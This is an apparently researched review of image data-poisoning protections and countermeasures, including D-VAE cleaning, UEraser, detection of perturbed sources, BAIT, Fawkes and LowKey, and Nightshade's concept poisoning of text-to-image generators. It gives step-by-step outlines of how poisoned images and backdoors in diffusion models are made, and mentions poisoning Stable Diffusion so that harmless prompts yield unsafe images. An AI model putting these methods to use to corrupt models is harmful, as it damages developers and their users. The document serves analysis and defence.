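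They argue that shortcuts are what it leaves out first. Consider one number in the code and two classes. Let $s$ be half the distance between the class averages, divided by the spread within each class. A good shortcut has a large $s$, because it differs a lot between classes and hardly at all within one. Once the number has been rescaled to the same average and spread as the bell curve, its divergence $D$ from that curve satisfies

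$$\tfrac12\ln(1+s^2)-\ln 2\ \le\ D\ \le\ \tfrac12\ln(1+s^2).$$

$D$ is at most 0.11 for a weak feature with $s=0.5$, but between 1.61 and 2.31 for a strong shortcut with $s=10$. A tight limit on divergence therefore restricts the shortcut most, while most real features, which vary a lot from one cat to the next, can pass. The argument assumes that features are independent and normally distributed, so it is more of an explanation than a guarantee. It is consistent with the experiments, in which networks trained on the autoencoder's output were more accurate than those trained on JPEGs of equal image quality.

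The full method, D-VAE, adds a second decoder that estimates the perturbation itself. It works from the image's code plus a set of numbers that the network learns for each class. If $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt image and $\hat{p}$ the estimated perturbation, the training loss is

$$\sum_i\Big[\|x_i-\hat{x}_i\|^2+\|(x_i-\hat{x}_i)-\hat{p}_i\|^2\Big]+\lambda\,\max(D,\,D_0).$$

The first term rewards a faithful copy. In the second term, the extra decoder tries to reproduce whatever the copy left out, which should be mostly perturbation. $D$ is now the divergence of the whole code, $\lambda$ is a weight, and $D_0$ sets how much information may pass. The exploiter needs the labels but no clean images. For CIFAR-10 he proceeds as follows:

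1. Train the network on the perturbed images with a tight limit, $D_0=1$, and subtract the estimated perturbation from each image.
2. Train a new network on the results with a looser limit, $D_0=3$, and subtract its estimates too.
3. Run the images through the second network again and keep the rebuilt versions as the training set.

With all of CIFAR-10 perturbed, a ResNet-18 trained on the cleaned images averaged 90.01% accuracy across eight kinds of perturbation, or 80.52% without the first cleaning step. JPEG compression averaged 82.64%, adversarial training 74.68% and greyscale 38.38%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, cleaning raised average accuracy from 4.67% to 75.00%.

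For partly perturbed data, Yu and colleagues detect the perturbed images and then clean them. The next table compares their results with the undefended accuracies that Liu and colleagues measured, for two perturbations at 8/255.

| Poisoned share | Error-minimising: no defence | JPEG | D-VAE | Targeted adversarial: no defence | JPEG | D-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91.95% | 85.03% | 93.50% | 91.41% | 85.10% | 90.55% |
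| 40% | 89.41% | 85.31% | 93.03% | 91.03% | 85.60% | 90.78% |
| 60% | 87.07% | 85.40% | 93.02% | 88.19% | 84.92% | 90.93% |
| 80% | 82.15% | 85.31% | 92.26% | 83.92% | 85.34% | 91.10% |
| 100% | 24.82% | 85.61% | 91.42% | 19.11% | 84.99% | 90.48% |

JPEG compression gives about 85% accuracy whatever share of the data is poisoned, so up to a share of 60% the exploiter would do better to train on the unprocessed images. D-VAE is worth using from about 60% upwards. Its advantage at lower shares is doubtful, because Yu's networks also scored about three points higher than Liu's on clean data. When 80% of the data is poisoned, D-VAE's gain of seven to ten points is too large for that difference to explain.

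### Would cleaning work against parameter matching?

Zhe and Sakuma cite *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, but their table of countermeasures includes neither compression nor a learned cleaning method. As of October 2026, no later paper seems to have tested either against the Parameter Matching Attack. This is the largest gap in the evidence for the attack, because an exploiter who suspects a perturbation would most likely try cleaning the data.

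A perturbation of 25/255 would probably survive simple compression better than the usual 8/255 does, but a learned method might still remove it. Yu and colleagues quadrupled the strength of synthetic noise, to about 18/255 per pixel value. Accuracy with compression fell from 79.91% to 41.41%, while accuracy with D-VAE, a learned method, was still 86.43%. Across five perturbations with raised limits, accuracy averaged 74.10% with compression and 87.63% with D-VAE.

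The exploiter would have to adjust D-VAE first. Its recommended settings assume that a perturbed image differs from the original by just under 8/255 on average, and the last step keeps the rebuilt image about that close to its input. At 25/255 the difference could be three times as large, so the rebuilt image might keep much of the perturbation. With a tighter limit, it would lose more of the picture. It is also unclear whether these perturbations follow a pattern that the extra decoder could learn for each class. Yu and colleagues couldn't separate targeted adversarial poisons from the images this way, although cleaning still worked against them.

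### Searching for damaging transformations

Qin, Gao and colleagues introduced adversarial augmentation in 2023 with a method called UEraser. Early in training, UEraser makes several randomly altered copies of each image, using three kinds of distortion, and trains the model on the copy with the highest loss. If the model relies on the shortcut, its loss is high on copies where the distortion broke the shortcut, so it keeps training on those copies.

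In *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (October 2026), Dang, Sura and Xiong tried to automate the choice of distortions. They train a surrogate on the perturbed images until it relies on the shortcut, then freeze it. A second program searches up to 18 operations, such as shearing, blurring and colour changes, for combinations that raise the surrogate's loss. A penalty for straying too far from the original image keeps the program from simply destroying it. The exploiter then trains a new model for 200 epochs on images altered this way. As a control, they drew the operations at random from the same list.

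All the training data was perturbed at 8/255, and the exploiter's model was a ResNet-18. The search used only error-minimising noise.

| Perturbation | Learned search | Random choice | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 80.0% | 77.29% | 83.88% |
| Autoregressive | 22.10% | 48.01% | 89.36% |
| Neural tangent | 54.95% | 80.28% | 90.21% |
| Self-ensemble | 78.06% | 70.76% | 89.74% |
| Targeted adversarial | 80.0% | 77.29% | 88.39% |
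| Deep Confuse | 70.34% | 90.44% | 89.66% |

The older UEraser beats the learned search on all six. The search finds distortions that suit the noise it trained on and may be useless against another kind, which is a serious weakness for an exploiter who doesn't know what the owner used. When Dang and colleagues repeated the search on neural tangent noise itself, accuracy rose to 85.88%, still below UEraser. (The first two columns show identical figures for error-minimising and targeted adversarial noise, so a copying error is likely in one of those rows.)

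UEraser's results vary between laboratories. Yu and colleagues reached only 49.14% accuracy with it against autoregressive noise. The longer training in the 2026 tests may explain part of the difference.

None of these tests included clean images. If the training data mixed clean and poisoned images, the surrogate would learn both the shortcut and the real content of the clean images. The search could then raise the surrogate's loss by destroying either one, so the exploiter might end up with distortions that damage both.

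### Finding the perturbed images

An exploiter who can tell which images are perturbed can delete them and train on the rest, which is the clean-subset baseline, or clean only the perturbed ones. Yu and colleagues also use D-VAE to identify these images. D-VAE estimates a perturbation even for a clean image, one typical of the image's class, so they add the estimated perturbation to every image in the mixture and train a classifier on the result, which is in effect fully perturbed. The classifier learns the shortcut. On the original mixture, it labels nearly all the perturbed images correctly, because they contain the pattern, and does much worse on the clean ones. Every image it labels correctly is therefore flagged as perturbed.

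This caught practically all the perturbed images at every share from 20% to 80%, for both error-minimising and synthetic noise, but it also flagged clean images. With 80% of the data perturbed, at least 96.8% of the flagged images were perturbed. At a share of 20%, this dropped to 70.9% for error-minimising noise and 47.2% for synthetic noise. In a training set of 50,000, the program would then flag all 10,000 images with synthetic noise and about 11,200 clean ones. If the exploiter deleted them all, he would lose more than a quarter of his clean data. Cleaning them does much less harm, since D-VAE lowered accuracy on entirely clean data only from 94.57% to 93.29%.

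Zhu and colleagues test a whole dataset at once by training a linear or two-layer network on it and calling the dataset perturbed if the network fits more than 70% of the images. A linear model can fit only 46.53% of clean CIFAR-10, but when they added a random class-wise pattern of 8/255, a linear model labelled 49,963 of the 50,000 images correctly. In another version, they brighten every image by half the full scale, which ruins the picture but not the pattern. They then train a network on the brightened images and check whether it can label the ordinary ones.

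The 70% rule suits a dataset that is entirely perturbed. Suppose a linear model could fit every perturbed image and the usual 47% of the clean ones. If 80% of the images were perturbed, the model would fit about 89% of the dataset, well over the limit. If 40% were perturbed, it would fit 68%, and the dataset would pass as clean. Under these generous assumptions, the test fails when less than about 44% of the dataset is perturbed.

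It is not known whether either kind of test would detect the Parameter Matching Attack. Both rely on finding a pattern that is easy to learn, and the failure of orthogonal projection suggests that the attack may not leave a linear pattern.

### Training one model per source

An exploiter who knows about the attack can use a cruder method that needs no theory about the perturbation. Scraped images usually come from several sources, so he can train a separate model on each. If an owner perturbed everything on her site, the model for that site is trained only on perturbed images and fails on clean test images, while the models for other sites do well. He then drops that site's images and trains his final model on the rest. Zhe and Sakuma tried this against their own attack and identified the perturbed sources in every case.

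The perfect score isn't surprising. On CIFAR-10, a model trained only on the perturbed images reaches 15% to 19% accuracy, while one trained on a few thousand clean images reaches about 70% or more. The share of perturbed images in the combined dataset doesn't affect this test, because each source is either all perturbed or all clean.

Zhe and Sakuma point out that the defence requires the exploiter to do extra training. Each model trains only on its own source, so with the same number of epochs, all of them together take about as many steps as one run on the whole dataset. The defence therefore roughly doubles the exploiter's computation, whereas adversarial training multiplies it by eight. The total is lower if the exploiter drops a source that supplies most of the images.

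He also needs test images that he can trust to be clean and correctly labelled. Without them, he might test each model on images held back from its own source, and a perturbed source would then look like his best one. Zhu and colleagues found that networks trained on images with any of five older perturbations scored at least 99.98% on held-back perturbed images but at most 15.27% on clean ones.

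The method fails when he can't separate the sources. If he buys a collection that someone else has already merged and shuffled, every random part of it contains the same share of perturbed images, so all the models do equally badly. The same problem arises on a platform where only some users perturb their uploads. With 80% of the images perturbed, the platform's model would score around 60%, which might still look suspicious. With 20% perturbed, it would score about 88%, and he would probably keep the source. He could sort the images by user instead, but a photographer's 200 pictures are too few to train a useful model, even if none are perturbed. If she photographs only dogs, her pictures can't train a ten-class classifier.

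A source can also fail without being poisoned. A model trained on clean paintings of animals may do badly on photographs of them, and the exploiter would then throw out good data.

An owner who expects this test could leave some of her images clean, so that a model trained on images from her site does reasonably well. But this would leave those images unprotected and lower the poisoned share of the exploiter's final dataset. Zhe and Sakuma didn't test whether the benefit outweighs these drawbacks.

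### Does it matter if the exploiter deletes the images?

Zhe and Sakuma argue that the perturbation serves its purpose of stopping unwanted use even when it is detected, because an exploiter who identifies the perturbed sources will stop using them, and that detection therefore still hampers such use and makes it more expensive. Their claim that the attack withstands adaptive countermeasures depends on this argument, because the only countermeasure they designed specifically for their attack defeated it every time.

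The argument is sound for an owner who only wants her images to be useless, since deleting them guarantees that they contribute nothing. She would also get what she wants if the exploiter recognised the perturbation and skipped her site next time.

An owner who wants to damage the model fails if the exploiter deletes the perturbed data. When 80% of the training data is perturbed, the Parameter Matching Attack seems to push accuracy 9 to 22 points below the clean-subset baseline. Dropping the perturbed source recovers those points, so the attack achieves no more than a weaker perturbation would have. The loss of accuracy also gives the exploiter a reason to look for the perturbed source, which the older methods mostly don't.

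The argument also assumes that the trainer deletes the perturbed images he finds. If he can clean them instead, he can train on them, and the owner fails whichever aim she had. With 80% of the data perturbed by older methods, the networks that Yu and colleagues trained after detection and cleaning reached 91% to 92% accuracy. In other laboratories, training on only the clean 20% gave 77% to 88%. The owner's cleaned photographs most likely account for the difference.

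## Pretrained models and exploiters who train later

An exploiter may not need to clean perturbed photographs if his model has already learned from other images. Nearly all the results so far come from networks that started with random parameters. But developers often download a pretrained model, which somebody else has trained on a large collection such as ImageNet, and fine-tune it, meaning that they continue training it on their own smaller dataset. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) describes a cheaper option, which is to leave the pretrained network unchanged and train only a linear model on the features it computes.

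The usual threat model also implicitly assumes that exploiters train soon after they collect the images. Experiments test a perturbation against the training methods of its time, but an exploiter can keep the images for years and use later methods.

### Why pretraining weakens a shortcut

*When Priors Backfire*, published in March 2026, compares the two ways of training on a fully perturbed CIFAR-10 with a perturbation size of 8/255. The exploiter trains a ResNet-18 and, in the pretrained case, fine-tunes all of its layers. BAIT is the paper's own method.

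| Perturbation | From scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | – | 84.10% |
| Error-minimising | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Transferable | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| Robust error-minimising | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| Synthetic | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| Game-theoretic | 13.25% | 23.17% |
| Universal generator | 41.34% | 65.70% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% |

The from-scratch figures for error-minimising and synthetic noise match those in the original papers to the second decimal, so the researchers probably copied them. Most of the gaps between the columns are far too large for this to matter.

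A toy example shows how pretraining can have this effect. Suppose the last layer of a network sees two features of a cat picture, one for the cat itself with strength $c$ and one for the hidden pattern with strength $p$. If both weights start at zero, the first training step raises each weight in proportion to its feature's strength, so the content supplies a fraction

$$\frac{c^2}{c^2+p^2}$$

of the score for "cat". A network with random parameters has no good cat feature yet. With $c=0.1$ and $p=1$, the content supplies 1% of the score, and almost nothing is left when a clean test image arrives without the pattern. A pretrained network already responds strongly to fur and ears. With $c=1$ and $p=0.2$, the content supplies 96%.

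The experiments are consistent with this explanation. As the researchers replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones, test accuracy fell steadily. They also found that when training on error-minimising noise, the parameters of a network trained from scratch soon almost stopped changing, while those of a pretrained network moved about as far as they did on clean images. The pretrained network's test accuracy rose along with its training accuracy.

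The fine-tuning in these tests was poor, though. Fine-tuning on clean data gave only 84.10% accuracy, about ten points less than other laboratories get from a ResNet-18 without pretraining. An exploiter who tuned the training properly would do better on clean images, and possibly on perturbed ones too. With the transferable noise, at least one pretrained vision transformer kept over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

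### How BAIT tries to overcome it

BAIT stands for "Binding Artificial perturbations to Incorrect Targets". The owner makes one pattern per class and trains it to overrule whatever the picture shows. If $x$ is an image of class $i$, $j$ is some other class, and $\delta^{(i)}$ and $\delta^{(j)}$ are the patterns for the two classes, she solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\delta^{(j)};\theta^*),\,j\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\delta^{(i)};\theta),\,i\big).$$

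The right-hand problem simulates the exploiter, who trains on cat pictures with the cat pattern and the label "cat". In the left-hand problem, the owner puts the truck pattern on a cat picture and adjusts the pattern until the model classifies the picture as "truck". Such a pattern is a stronger signal than the features the pretrained network finds in the cat. The owner publishes only matching pairs, so each truck picture has the truck pattern and keeps its correct label. In the toy example, BAIT makes $p$ large even in a network that already has a large $c$.

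The program approximates the nested problem by looking one training step ahead:

1. Copy the pretrained surrogate and train the copy for one step on images with their own class's pattern.
2. Put other classes' patterns on the images, and change the patterns so that the copy predicts those other classes.
3. Train the surrogate itself for one step on images with the updated patterns and correct labels, then start again.

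The program chooses harder wrong classes over time, starting with the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, then a random one, and finally the one with the lowest probability. The exploiter's accuracy was 23.68% with only the first stage, 20.60% with the first two, and 14.40% with all three.

Older methods still protect data less well than BAIT when the owner gives them a pretrained surrogate. The exploiter's accuracy fell only from 61.82% to 59.84% with error-minimising noise, and from 74.46% to 56.08% with robust error-minimising noise. BAIT works almost as well without pretraining. On CIFAR-100, the exploiter reached 22.83% when BAIT's surrogate started from random parameters and 20.77% when it was pretrained. Most of BAIT's benefit therefore seems to come from training the patterns on wrong classes.

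In the main tests, the owner's surrogate had the same architecture and pretraining as the exploiter's network, details she wouldn't normally know. When the exploiter had pretrained on CIFAR-100 instead of ImageNet, his accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still only 20.58%. JPEG compression at quality 20 raised accuracy to just 27.48%, but at quality 10 it raised accuracy to 68.08%, close to the 73.95% for clean images compressed the same way. The researchers didn't test averaging, to which class-wise noise is vulnerable.

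### BAIT with part of the data clean

The researchers then perturbed between 10% and 90% of CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned the pretrained ResNet-18 on each mixture. They also fine-tuned it on each clean subset alone.

| Poisoned share | Clean subset alone | BAIT mixture | Difference | Error-minimising mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.13% | 83.06% | −0.07 | 83.58% |
| 20% | 82.97% | 82.94% | −0.03 | 83.41% |
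| 30% | 82.20% | 81.67% | −0.53 | 83.32% |
| 40% | 81.40% | 81.51% | +0.11 | 83.08% |
| 50% | 80.02% | 81.11% | +1.09 | 83.04% |
| 60% | 78.40% | 79.43% | +1.03 | 82.37% |
| 70% | 76.96% | 78.13% | +1.17 | 81.24% |
| 80% | 73.88% | 74.95% | +1.07 | 80.52% |
| 90% | 67.57% | 71.88% | +4.31 | 77.28% |
| 100% | – | 14.40% | – | 61.82% |

*When Priors Backfire* counts the small deficits at 10%, 20% and 30% as a success, but the largest is about half a point. The figures are averages of five runs, and the table doesn't report how much the runs varied. At 40% the deficit becomes a small gain, although harmful images should do more damage as their share grows.

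BAIT does much better by the milder standard of making images useless for training. Interpolating between the results for clean subsets shows that, when 80% of the training images were perturbed, the 40,000 BAIT images raised accuracy about as much as 1,700 extra clean images would have. The same number of images with error-minimising noise raised it about as much as 17,000 extra clean images. The transferable noise gave 83.03% accuracy at this share, only a percentage point below training on all 50,000 clean images, so it gave the images almost no protection.

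Pretraining can thus weaken the protection that the older methods give. An exploiter who trains from scratch gains little from their perturbed images, but one who fine-tunes a pretrained model can gain a lot, even when he already has clean images.

### Freezing the early layers

An exploiter can also freeze some of the pretrained layers, so that training on perturbed images can't alter them. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, from May 2026, tests this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, whose layers form four blocks. With autoregressive noise on every image, training from scratch gave 13.91% accuracy, while freezing the first two pretrained blocks gave 79.27%. Freezing the last two instead gave 12.41%. The difference was smaller with error-minimising noise, where accuracy was 64.93% with the first two blocks frozen and 43.15% with the last two frozen.

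The researchers attribute this to filtering. Natural images have most of their energy in coarse patterns, while the perturbations have relatively more in finer ones. Early layers that learned from natural images respond weakly to the finer patterns, so little of the perturbation reaches the layers that are still learning. In the first two frozen blocks, the features of a clean image and its perturbed version had a cosine similarity above 0.98. The experiment compares frozen pretrained layers with training from scratch but seems to leave out a pretrained network with nothing frozen, so it can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of freezing.

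An owner could compute her perturbations against the pretrained network. When the researchers did this with the exploiter's own weights, the best version held his accuracy to 28% in the hardest of their settings. With other pretrained weights, his accuracy rose to 45% or more. Their own method, Shallow Semantic Camouflage, is meant to depend less on a particular set of weights. It trains the surrogate's early layers so that their texture statistics for perturbed images match a reference network's statistics for the clean originals. The surrogate then filters images much as a pretrained network would, and the perturbation has to work despite that filtering.

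This reduced accuracy to 32.96% with an ImageNet-pretrained network whose early layers were frozen, compared with 46.88% to 66.77% for seven older methods. When the researchers strengthened the filter with a special kind of pretraining, accuracy rose to 47.17%. The comparison doesn't include BAIT, and every training image was perturbed, so the results provide little evidence about mixtures of clean and perturbed images.

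### The Parameter Matching Attack and pretraining

Zhe and Sakuma report tests of the Parameter Matching Attack only against models trained from scratch. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a test against a pretrained model. The large drops in accuracy on partly clean data therefore apply only to training from scratch, which a realistic exploiter might well avoid.

The attack may be weaker against a pretrained network. It adjusts the perturbations along the training path of a small network that starts from scratch, whereas a pretrained network starts from different weights. A pretrained network also needs to learn less from the exploiter's clean images. On the other hand, perturbations of 25/255 are three times as large as those in the pretraining studies, and BAIT's success suggests that working with wrong labels can help against pretrained features. The owner could start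 both her simulated model and her destination model from public pretrained weights, but she would have to guess which weights the exploiter uses. In the tests with frozen layers, perturbations fitted to one set of weights transferred badly to others.

### The argument from waiting

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that no perturbation can protect people from face recognition for long. The perturbation in a scraped copy is fixed, while the exploiter can use any training method available when he trains, including ones invented after the owner uploaded the picture.

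Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe this as a game in rounds. In each round, the owner publishes new pictures, perhaps with a better perturbation, and the exploiter trains on everything he has collected so far. Suppose she uses one method in 2020 and a stronger one in 2022, and in 2023 he finds a way of training that defeats the 2020 method. He can then train on only the 2020 pictures, and he wins every later round too, for as long as her face stays recognisable. They cite evidence that a model trained on someone's pictures at 20 can still recognise the person at 30. This isn't an arms race, because the owner can't protect pictures she has already published against the exploiter's new method.

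### Fawkes and LowKey

They tested the argument on two tools that let people perturb their own portraits. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and had 500,000 downloads by April 2021, when a major update appeared. LowKey, a web application, followed in January 2021. Both target systems that use a pretrained network to convert each photograph into a list of numbers, compare a new photograph's numbers with the stored ones, and return the name attached to the closest match. The tools change the pictures a user posts so that their numbers no longer resemble those of her unperturbed photographs.

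The experiments used over 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run, one person perturbed all her pictures in the training set, and the researchers measured how often the system failed to recognise her in new, clean photographs. They repeated this with 20 different people.

The tools worked against WebFace, an older recognition network, which had error rates of 55% to 77% for protected users and 8% for unprotected people. The researchers then ran the public tools on pictures of 265 other people and fine-tuned WebFace on the clean and perturbed versions together. After 500 training steps with 32 images each, the error rate for protected users was no higher than for anyone else. A separate detector recognised perturbed pictures with 99.8% precision and recall.

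This exploiter knows which tools people use, but one who knows nothing about them can switch to a newer network. The original Fawkes substantially raised the error rate only on WebFace, its surrogate network. The updated version produced a 100% error rate on its new surrogate and worked on several older networks, but failed against MagFace, published in March 2021. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces. That model's error rate was about 8% without protection and only 16% with LowKey.

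The release dates don't quite show that an exploiter has to wait for newer models. MagFace appeared a month before the Fawkes update that it defeated, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey, although the method for adapting CLIP was newer. The original Fawkes failed even against networks that were already old. These results mainly show that a perturbation made for a few known networks may not work on others. That is worse for the owner, because the exploiter might not have to wait.

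A separate experiment with ImageNet gives better evidence about the effect of time. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made adversarial examples with perturbations of size 16/255 against four networks available in 2015, then tested them on later networks. A network from December 2015 labelled 8% of them correctly, and a vision transformer from October 2020 labelled 57% correctly. Accuracy did not rise steadily, as one network from 2018 reached 49% and another from 2019 reached 26%. The experiment used the images against models that were already trained, so it concerns poisoning only indirectly. It is most directly relevant to tools like Fawkes, which depend on fooling networks that their makers never saw. Synthetic and autoregressive noise need no surrogate model, and later cleaning methods are the more relevant threat to them.

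### Do delay and new perturbations help?

An owner could reply that she doesn't need permanent protection, only enough to delay exploiters and make extra work for them, much as Zhe and Sakuma argue about detection. Whether a delay is enough depends on how quickly the images lose their value. A year may satisfy a sports agency that sells pictures of this week's matches, but not a person hiding from a stalker, whose face will be much the same next year. The extra work may also be small. Adapting WebFace took 500 training steps, and an exploiter who waits needs little beyond storage, since other people do the research.

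A user could also put better perturbations on her new pictures, but in the face experiments this did not make up for the weaker ones on her old pictures. When half of a user's pictures carried the original Fawkes perturbation and half the updated one, the error rate on the surrogate model used to make the update was 6%, compared with 100% when all of them carried the update. One good match is enough for the system to identify the user, and the old pictures provided it. Even a single unperturbed picture greatly weakened the protection.

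A classifier of ordinary objects doesn't rely on single matches, so one old picture matters much less, but a large number of them can still weaken the protection. If an owner has published 50,000 images with a perturbation that the exploiter can now defeat, and adds 10,000 with a new one, he can use the old images as clean data. Although she has perturbed every image, her poisoned share is only about 17%, well below the 40% that Zhe and Sakuma consider necessary for their attack.

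Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that models trained by gradient descent keep relying on faint signals that people don't see, so owners will be able to make protective perturbations for future systems too. This doesn't contradict the argument that an exploiter can save pictures and wait for a better model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues agree that someone could design a new perturbation to fool CLIP, but it would not protect pictures already in an exploiter's archive. Perturbing each user's pictures with secret random choices might stop an exploiter from using a public tool to train a model that resists the perturbations. However, they consider designing such a method an open problem and expect it to fail against later models anyway.

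They also worry that people who trust the tool will post pictures they would otherwise have kept private, and end up with less privacy than before. This concern is strongest for family photographs. A professional photographer has to show her work anyway, so if the perturbation fails in three years, she is little worse off apart from the change in how her pictures look.

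## Nightshade and the poisoning of single concepts in image generators

Nightshade is a tool that Shawn Shan and others at the University of Chicago presented in 2024 for artists whose work ends up in the training data of image generators. It is meant to spoil what a generator produces for a single word, such as "bird". That is a much smaller target than a classifier's overall accuracy, which a photographer with 2,000 pictures in a collection of a million can't realistically lower. A generator poisoned this way still works for most other words, so one such attack isn't availability poisoning in the full sense, though hundreds at once can come close to it.

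### How an image generator learns a word

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion learn from pictures with captions. Most are latent diffusion models, which work on a compressed version of each picture instead of its pixels. A pretrained encoder, usually part of a variational autoencoder, turns the picture into a shorter list of numbers. The training program adds random noise to this list and trains a second network to remove the noise, with the caption as a hint. The trained network can then turn pure noise and the words "a photo of a bird" into a list of numbers, which a decoder converts into a picture. The part of the network that connects words with visual features is called cross-attention.

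Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), from the Chicago lab that made Nightshade, point out in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* that the encoder stays fixed while the generator trains. The artist's task is therefore easier than that of an owner who uses the Parameter Matching Attack. Both want a small change in the pixels to act like a wrong label, but the artist only has to mislead this fixed network.

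### Few pictures per word

Nightshade depends on concept sparsity, the fact that any one word appears in very few of a dataset's captions. A small number of poisoned images can therefore make up a large share of the training images captioned with that word.

In one of Ding's tests, 200 of the 20,000 training images (1%) were poisoned to link "bird" with chandeliers. If 1% of the other 19,800 images showed birds, there would be 198 clean bird images, so about half of the model's examples of "bird" would be poisoned. Similarly, if the photographer's 2,000 pictures all show lighthouses, and the collection of a million has 2,000 other pictures of lighthouses, hers make up half of the examples of "lighthouse".

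A number of poisoned images that works in a small training set may do very little in a large one. If lighthouses appear in 0.01% of a billion clean pictures, there are 100,000 clean images of them, and an attacker's 2,000 poisoned images make up about 2% of the total for the word.

A model that has seen few pictures captioned "wolf" can still learn something about wolves from pictures of dogs, so clean pictures of dogs could partly undo the poisoning of "wolf". Nightshade's developers therefore also counted the pictures in LAION-Aesthetic, a popular training set, for each word together with its related words, and found that these were scarce too.

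### Making a poisoned picture

Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe how Nightshade makes its perturbations. For a picture of a bird, the process is roughly this:

1. Choose a picture that both people and ordinary classifiers recognise as a bird.
2. Choose an unrelated concept as the destination, such as a chandelier.
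3. Use an image generator to make a picture of a chandelier.
4. Run both pictures through the encoder and measure how far apart the results are.
5. Change the bird picture's pixels slightly to reduce this distance, keeping the visible change within a limit, and repeat.
6. Publish the result as a picture of a bird.

If $E$ is the encoder, $x$ the bird picture and $x_A$ the generated chandelier, the perturbation $\delta$ solves

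$$\min_{\delta}\ \|E(x+\delta)-E(x_A)\|\quad\text{where the visible change is at most}\ \epsilon .$$

People still see a bird in the perturbed image, and the caption is correct. But the generator trains on the encoder's output, which now resembles the output for an image of a chandelier, so it learns to connect the word "bird" with chandeliers.

A small change to each pixel can have this effect because the changes add up. Suppose one of the encoder's numbers is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. If every pixel value changes by 8/255, about 0.031, in the direction that raises the sum, the sum increases by $10{,}000\times0.01\times0.031\approx3.1$. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the sum typically moves by only about 0.03. The pixel changes therefore have to be coordinated to work, which also makes the perturbation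 easier to detect.

### Poisoning one word

Nightshade's developers first tried ordinary pictures with wrong captions, and needed 500 to 1,000 of them to corrupt a concept such as "dog". With optimised pictures, the number falls to about 100, according to Ding and colleagues.

Ding and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5: one on clean data, one on data that poisoned "fish" to produce bicycles, and one on data that poisoned "bird" to produce chandeliers. They then gave each the prompt "a photo of bird" and the same starting noise. The clean model and the "fish"-poisoned model both drew a bird, so poisoning "fish" did not visibly damage "bird" in this test. The "bird"-poisoned model drew a chandelier, and its cross-attention was strongest where the chandelier appeared. This demonstration used one prompt, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't give a success rate.

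Martin and colleagues report from Nightshade's evaluation that poisoning "dog" also affected the related words "wolf" and "puppy". The generator receives each word as a list of numbers, and related words have similar lists, so a change to what it draws for one tends to carry over to the others. A user therefore can't always avoid the damage by choosing a synonym.

*On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2023) provides separate evidence of this spread. The researchers poisoned Stable Diffusion so that harmless prompts would produce unsafe pictures. They targeted one concept and then tried others from a list of cat, dog, truck and airplane. They measured how similar two concepts were by having the original model draw 100 pictures of each and comparing numerical descriptions of the pictures. The poisoning also affected prompts they had not targeted, which they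 attribute to similarity between the concepts.

### Hundreds of words at once

Ding and colleagues also poisoned between 100 and 500 words in the same model, chosen at random from the 500 most frequent nouns in LAION-Aesthetic captions. They used only 40 poisoned pictures per word and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 images in total. They then prompted the model for seashells and balloons, which were neither poisoned nor closely related to any poisoned word. As the number of poisoned words rose, the pictures became incoherent and the cross-attention turned into scattered noise. They call this "model implosion". It also happened to a model trained from scratch with 500 poisoned words.

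This result comes closest to making a whole generator unusable, but the poisoned share is no longer small. At 40 poisoned pictures per word, one word requires poisoning only 0.08% of the training set, but 100 words require 8%, and 500 words require 20,000 pictures, or 40%. Zhe and Sakuma consider the same 40% share necessary for attacking a classifier. A few hundred artists could poison that many pictures, but their work would have to make up a comparable share of a commercial dataset.

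Implosion is still a strong result by the stricter of the two standards for partial poisoning. The model fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.5 could already draw seashells and balloons before it was trained on the poisoned pictures, so the exploiter would clearly have been better off without them. Few attacks on classifiers leave the exploiter worse off.

To explain implosion, Ding and colleagues treat words and pictures as two maps that training has to line up. Words that are close on one map should correspond to pictures that are close on the other. For two words $y_1$ and $y_2$ and their matching pictures $x_1$ and $x_2$, a good alignment roughly satisfies

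$$D_{\text{img}}(x_1,x_2)\ \propto\ D_{\text{txt}}(y_1,y_2),$$

where each $D$ measures distance on one of the maps. Poisoning "bird" towards chandeliers puts one word in the wrong place, and the model can learn it as an exception. If "bird" also has to match chandeliers, "fish" bicycles and "apple" hats, and so on for hundreds of words, many neighbours on the word map belong far apart on the picture map. A model that can't fit all the exceptions may settle for a compromise between them, and some of the places it ends up in don't correspond to any recognisable picture.

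"Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models" defines a measure of how hard it is to align words with visual features during training, and proves that this difficulty increases with the number of poisoned words. The paper conjectures that a hard alignment makes the model implode, and its experiments support this. In those experiments, invisibly altered pictures, as in Nightshade, required more poisoned words to do the same damage as wrongly captioned pictures.

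Later work treats implosion as a known effect. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) describes a method for planting backdoors for many concepts without breaking the model, which implosion makes difficult. The paper attributes implosion partly to overlapping cross-attention, where several poisoned concepts compete for the same region of a picture. The method is meant for attackers who need the model to keep working, so it isn't a defence for a company that wants to train on poisoned art. But it does suggest that poisoning many concepts need not always ruin the whole model.

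### When a machine writes the captions

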